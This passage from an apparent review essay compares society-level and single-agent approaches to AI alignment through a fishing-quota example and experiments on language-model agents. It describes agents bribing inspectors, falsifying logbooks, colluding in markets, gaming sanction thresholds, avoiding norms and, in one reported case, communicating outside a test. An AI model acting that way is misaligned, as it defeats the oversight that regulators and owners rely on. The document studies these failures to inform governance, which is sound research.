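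An agent may not need to break the rule. If the quota counts only fish landed at the port, an agent can legally transfer its extra catch to a buyer's ship at sea, and each owner still loses 0.5. *Can we rely on law* gives the example of the "pocket battleship", a warship designed to get around Article 190 of the Treaty of Versailles. The paper argues that legal systems probably can't eliminate loopholes but can manage them, though their methods are leaky and slow and AI will speed up the search for new loopholes. Being able to change the rules therefore helps less when agents adapt faster than legislators. If the port revises its quota once a season and the agents find a new gap every week, the rules will be out of date for most of the season.

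The port also needs an inspector. Suppose it uses another software agent, which aims to maximise its own income. A boat's agent can pay the inspector 1 to ignore a catch. The boat's owner still gains 1.5, the inspector gains 1, and the other nine owners lose 0.5 each. The port could appoint a second agent to watch the inspector, but that agent would need watching too. A high p set out in the rules won't hold in practice unless somebody in the chain applies the rules because it has the right aims.

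Human institutions have the same problem and often handle it by having parties with opposed interests watch each other, as buyers and suppliers did in Compranet, the Mexican procurement system. The other nine owners would have good reason to expose the bribe, but they would have to discover it first. This defence is weaker if one agent is much more capable than the others or if several agents can agree on a scheme that their owners don't notice.

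Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make it more deferential and easier to control. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* summarises the three principles he proposed in his book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A fishing agent built this way would have a reason to ask before falsifying a logbook, because it would learn something about its objective if the owner objected. This is the strongest argument for working on the agent itself. A fine changes which actions are profitable, but an agent that wants what people want has no reason to look for a way around it.

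However, the owners in this example have conflicting preferences. An extra catch gives one owner 3 but takes a total of 5 from all ten, so the total falls by 2. An agent that served everyone equally would leave the fish alone, but one that served only its owner would take the catch, even if it had learned his preferences perfectly. Russell's principles prevent overfishing only if "human preferences" includes those of the other owners, and then something has to stop each owner from buying a more selfish agent.

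Russell writes that AI needs a "theory of sociotechnical embedding", which he compares to city planning in relation to architecture, and that success depends on the real consequences of deployment. He also doubts that the market will choose well among AI systems, partly because their costs can fall on outsiders. His disagreement with Chopra and Singh is therefore mostly about which problem is more urgent. He is concerned with general-purpose systems that could take control from people, in which case a regulator might not get a chance to revise the rules.

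### Contracts with gaps

In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield connected the two levels through the economics of contracts. Hadfield-Menell had earlier co-written an influential paper on machines that learn a person's objective by cooperating with them, a central idea in the single-agent framing. A complete contract would specify what the hired party should do in every possible situation and align that party's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims. Nobody can write one for a complicated job. If 20 yes-or-no circumstances matter on a fishing trip, such as whether there is a storm or the engine has failed, they can combine in more than a million ways.

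Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the objective that a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. Human contracts work despite their gaps because culture and law supply unwritten terms. A skipper paid by the box knows that he may not cut another boat's nets to get more fish, but a program rewarded for each box has only the reward to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around them.

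This explains why alignment needs both the society and the individual agent. The society provides the missing terms, but they are of no use to an agent that can't recognise and apply them. Agents that understand a norm's purpose are also a more promising answer to loopholes than a longer rulebook, because an agent that understood what the quota was for would know that transferring fish at sea defeats its purpose.

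But an agent can understand a term without respecting it. The skipper leaves the nets alone partly because he could lose his licence or his friends. A program might predict exactly what a judge would say about the transfer at sea and use the prediction to avoid ever coming before one. Designers would again have to either make the implied terms part of the agent's goals or penalise the agent for breaking them.

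*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to large language models. It treats the instructions and rewards a developer gives a model as an incomplete contract, and looks to social, economic and contractual practice for ways to fill the gaps. It also proposes treating the gaps as an opportunity for people to help decide how a model should behave, through interfaces designed for the purpose, instead of leaving the developer to perfect the specification. The other nine owners could then object to the extra catch, but only if whoever runs the interface invites them.

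### Aligning agents and institutions together

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that institutions need aligning as much as machines do. It starts from the premise that an AI system can match its operator's intentions perfectly and still harm other people, as in the fishing example. But it doesn't assume that existing rules will correct this, because companies, markets and regulators may be pursuing the wrong things too. It proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value.

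Edelman and colleagues' main example is a recommendation system. A user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the system records this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. At each level, some of what the user cared about is lost. They blame such failures on incentives at one level that distort values at another, on collective goals that are hard to express, and on laws and democratic procedures that take years to change.

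Edelman and colleagues think the way designers represent values makes these problems worse. A ranking of preferences doesn't show whether someone keeps scrolling out of love for his friends or out of addiction. Written principles are too loose. An AI system told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and could defend any of these as helpful. They want "thick models of value", which impose a structure on what can count as a value and record the reasons behind it.

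Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and others. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began with a biblical position came to talk about helping her consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people with opposed opinions can accept a common procedure. It doesn't show that an AI system or an institution guided by the graph would behave better, since the method did not include choosing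 the system's actual responses.

For the fishing ground, a thick model might record that an owner wants a large catch so that he can keep his crew and leave the business to his daughter, which requires the fish stock to last. The owners might then agree on a quota more easily. But an owner with these values would still gain 2.5 from an extra catch if the others held back. Edelman and colleagues observe that people in such situations often ask what would happen if everyone did the same. An agent that reasoned this way would compare −2 with 0 and leave the fish.

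Such an agent can be exploited by others that only claim to reason this way, and Edelman and colleagues list how to protect negotiating agents from them as an open question. They also propose AI representatives that would negotiate for citizens at the speed of other AI systems, because ordinary democratic decisions are too slow. This would help with loopholes, but it would give more control of the institution to agents whose own aims somebody has to check. The programme is more complete than either view it combines, and correspondingly harder to carry out. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

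### What would decide between them

Evidence could settle whether the port needs to examine agents' internal workings. Chopra and Singh base accountability on public relationships that hold whatever an agent believes or intends, so the port can manage without examining any agent's reasoning. An advocate of the single-agent framing can reply that good conduct under inspection is a poor guide to what an agent will do once it has learned to avoid inspection. Researchers could test this by rating the same agents once by their internal workings and once by their record on a well-policed fishing ground, then putting them where detection seemed unlikely. If the internal examination predicted who would overfish and the record did not, the port would have good reason to demand access to the agents' internal workings before admitting them. If the record predicted overfishing just as well, the port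 could do without that access. If neither predicted it, the port would have to make overfishing impossible or exclude the agents.

They also disagree about how capable agents can become before rules stop working. An experiment could test this by keeping the agents' objective and the rules fixed, introducing increasingly capable agents, and measuring how often they evaded detection or found a legal way around the quota. In a second version, the inspectors and rule-makers should improve too, since real institutions can also use AI. If detection stayed above 5/6 in that version and the port closed loopholes before they did much damage, the society-level approach would have passed a demanding test. If evasion still grew, a port that relied on fines would have to change the agents' objective. Experiments on whether language-model agents follow social rules provide some early evidence, but they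 can't settle what much more capable systems would do.

Evidence can settle only part of the question of whose values count. Researchers could give each owner an agent that serves him faithfully and see whether the group overfishes. The arithmetic implies that it will if the agents decide separately. If they negotiated and kept to a quota of their own, the port would need fewer rules from outside, and aligning each agent with its owner would achieve more than Edelman and colleagues expect. No such experiment could show whether the port should choose equal shares or the plan that favours the three large boats, or whether people who don't own a boat should have a say. Someone with the authority to make those decisions would still have to make them, even if every agent did exactly what its designers intended.

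## Whether social rules hold for language-model agents

A port that controls fishing agents with a fine relies on three assumptions. The first is that the agents deal with each other only through channels the port controls, as in an electronic institution, where AMELI carried every message. The second is that inspectors can observe violations. The third is that the agents respond to rules and sanctions as the port intends, by catching less fish rather than falsifying logbooks.

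Agents built on large language models make the last assumption harder to check. The programmer of a BOID agent chooses how it ranks obligations against desires, and can look up that ranking. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a black box whose knowledge lies in the weights of billions of connections. A developer can state a new fact in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, but this affects only the current session, and retraining the model is expensive. The same limits apply to a rule in the prompt.

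### The same firms under three regimes

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether an institution changes these agents' behaviour. Two agents play firms that can each make the same two products. In every round they decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see the last 30 rounds of market data and keep notes. In an earlier version of this game, language models often divided the market, each specialising in one product.

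The researchers detect this from how far each firm specialises and how concentrated the sales of each product are. They measure concentration by adding the squares of the two firms' market shares. If one firm makes 80 units and the other 5, the result is about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for an equal split. They compare both measures with the values expected from independent competitors, and grade each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

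One group of firms had no rules. A second had a prompt that banned collusion but set no penalty. The third faced an institution whose software read the market data and could issue warnings, fines of up to a whole round's profit and suspensions. A public file set out these consequences in advance, and firms could earn back good standing. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against themselves and each other, for six pairings, each run 15 times under every regime.

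| Regime | Mean grade, all pairings | Runs with severe collusion | Mean grade, GPT-5 Mini against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 2.93 |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% | 3.60 |
| Enforced institution | 1.82 | 5.6% | 2.07 |

The institution lowered the mean grade in all six pairings. The ban alone made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, explain that an instruction in a prompt states a duty but sets no penalty for violating it.

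The threat of sanctions did not make most firms comply from the start. The institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It also judged firms by the same two measures the researchers used to grade the results, so a firm that learned to stay just inside the limits would look competitive. For example, one condition for relief from sanctions is a concentration of at most 0.65, which a firm with 77% of a market would meet. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage such gaming. The firms' average profit fell from 79,829 to 66,815, but fines also reduce profits, so this doesn't show that customers paid less. Comparing prices under the three regimes would test that better.

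The experiment is strong evidence that penalties can change what language-model agents do when a written ban does not. It provides no evidence for the other two assumptions, because the firms had no private channel and the software had access to everything they produced.

### Fisheries where the agents make the laws

The best-known early test of language models on shared resources is GovSim (2024), in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, mostly because the agents failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Those models are now old, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also describes SanctSim, a 2025 experiment in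 which agents could pay to punish others who did not contribute. Models built for reasoning more often opted out of punishing and let others bear the cost of cooperation.

*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that GovSim's environment enforces none of the outcomes it scores, so GovSim could not show what an institution would add. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents create an institution. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the group can take 50 units every round, well above the 35 it needs. If the capacity falls to 56, the group can take only 28, which is enough for four of the five agents.

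In half the runs, agents could propose laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each program, the agents voted on it, and the software then applied it in every later round. Rehm ran each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times in each condition. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved.

| Capacity of the lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
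|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the first row is large but not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. It also varied by model, with laws helping five of the eight models and hurting one, Mistral Small 4. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which put agents in government roles under three systems of rules, suggests that failures may depend less on the model than on the institution. The market experiment fits that view better than the fishery experiment does.

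When fish were scarce, agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. Of the proposals whose test run named the agent to be expelled, 1.6% passed. Rehm then put a single law to repeated votes, changing only how it worked and how the ballot presented it. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects. In another test, agents' willingness to approve their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one sentence in the prompt. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore influence the result more than the agents who vote.

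Whether the agents were wrong to refuse is debatable. Rehm's measure counts a group that expels a member as a success, since nobody in it starves, but someone who puts fairness first might prefer to share the shortage. A reserve of 100 units in a common treasury made sharing possible and raised success in the harshest condition from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

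### Learning a rule that nobody has stated

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped that AI systems could use the norms around them to fill gaps in their instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Gillian Hadfield, have since tested whether language models can discover such norms. *NormGym* places one language model among five to nine scripted agents in a simulated café, shop or similar setting. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by a particular door or queueing in a zigzag. Nobody tells the model the norm, but a red cross appears on any agent that breaks it. After 200 steps of learning, the model has to complete new tasks without any violations.

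Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. None of the four smaller models exceeded 3.3%. People reached 88.0% on a sample of 25 norms, although this figure overstates typical human performance because it uses the best performance on each norm. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm.

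The models learned mostly from their own penalties. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, and changed its mind only when it received a penalty itself. If fishing agents learn the same way, the other nine will learn very little when one boat is fined. Reputation would be a weak way to spread norms among AI agents for the same reason.

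The norms had no purpose that could have helped a model guess them, so a norm with a purpose, such as a fishing quota, might be easier to learn. In other ways the test was easier than real life, because sanctions were immediate, public and never mistaken, and the norm never changed.

The results from NormGym and the market experiment seem to conflict on whether stating a rule helps. This is probably because obeying a NormGym norm requires only a short detour, whereas obeying the ban on collusion means giving up profit. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it matches Conte and Castelfranchi's distinction between agents that need information and agents that need a reason to obey.

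### Violations that leave no evidence

In the market and in NormGym, software could detect violations from complete records. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) varied how well inspectors could detect them. Its agents were simple simulated learners, not language models. They reported information to a group and could gain by reporting falsely. When 10% of reports were inspected, the group's decisions were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 26.5% without inspections. When inspectors could not tell false reports from true ones, sanctions had no effect at any of the four levels of severity. This second result was almost inevitable in the simulation, because a penalty that never depends on what an agent did gives it no reason to act differently.

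Han then tried a similar task with Llama and Mistral language models. The models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, whether or not anyone checked, so Han did not extend the test. This is mildly reassuring about those models in that task. But because none of them lied, it doesn't show whether inspections deter a language model that is inclined to lie.

An agent can also defeat a rule without breaking it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms, for example by making a norm no longer apply. If the auction house at Blanes suspended its reserve price during a glut, a selling program could hold back fish until it had enough to cause one, and the house would record a valid exception. Alcaraz worked with agents that learn by trial and error, so the work is only indirect evidence about language models,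 but language-model agents also pursue goals under rules that have exceptions.

### Coordination that the institution did not arrange

Agents can also develop conventions that no institution set. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied groups of 24 agents built on four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. In each interaction, two agents chose a letter from a list of ten, and both scored if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

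Some letters won more often than chance would predict, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this bias, because it appeared only after agents had built up different histories of matches and failures.

The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. Once this committed minority reached a critical size, the whole group switched. This size depended on the model and the convention, and overturning a letter that groups tended to favour took a larger minority. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and choosing a letter is far simpler than fixing a price. But the experiment shows a weakness in control by filtering, because a platform could check every message, find each one legitimate and still miss a small group changing what everyone does. *Governance by Design* (2026) similarly argues that helpful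 norms, such as agents cautioning each other about risky proposals, remain unreliable and invisible to human overseers without formal institutions.

In this case, the agents used the channel the experimenters gave them. But the first assumption failed more seriously in July 2026, when supposedly isolated agents at the AI company OpenAI communicated and acted together outside their test, as METR's evaluators found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

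### Imperfect institutions and deployed agents

These experiments involved between two and 200 agents, each with a short list of possible actions. The agents could not open new accounts, hire other agents or change the software that monitored them, and no owner could replace a law-abiding agent with a more profitable one. The results therefore don't show how often violations by deployed agents would be detected, or whether fines that worked on GPT-5 Mini would work on a much more capable model with internet access. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues include larger groups and direct communication between firms in their list of future tests.

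A good case remains for institutions that work only part of the time. Han's simulated group did much better when one report in ten was inspected. The market software was set to avoid false accusations even if it missed some early collusion, yet severe collusion became rare. Stating rules clearly also helps agents that would comply if they knew what to do, as GPT-5.6 Sol mostly did in NormGym.

Weak enforcement can also do harm, as the port's fine did when detection fell just short of the threshold. But all ten fishing agents gained equally from an extra catch. If agents differ in what they gain, better detection would deter some before others, and partial enforcement would be more useful. Experiments with identical or nearly identical agents are a poor guide to which pattern a real market would follow.

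An institution that fails to prevent a violation can still be useful afterward. The market software recorded every warning, fine and piece of evidence in a log that it could add to but not rewrite. With such a log, a regulator could trace how firms got around a threshold and then change the threshold, as the regulator in Chopra and Singh's mortgage story changed the lending norms. This works only if the agents cannot tamper with the log and the harm is still small enough to repair.
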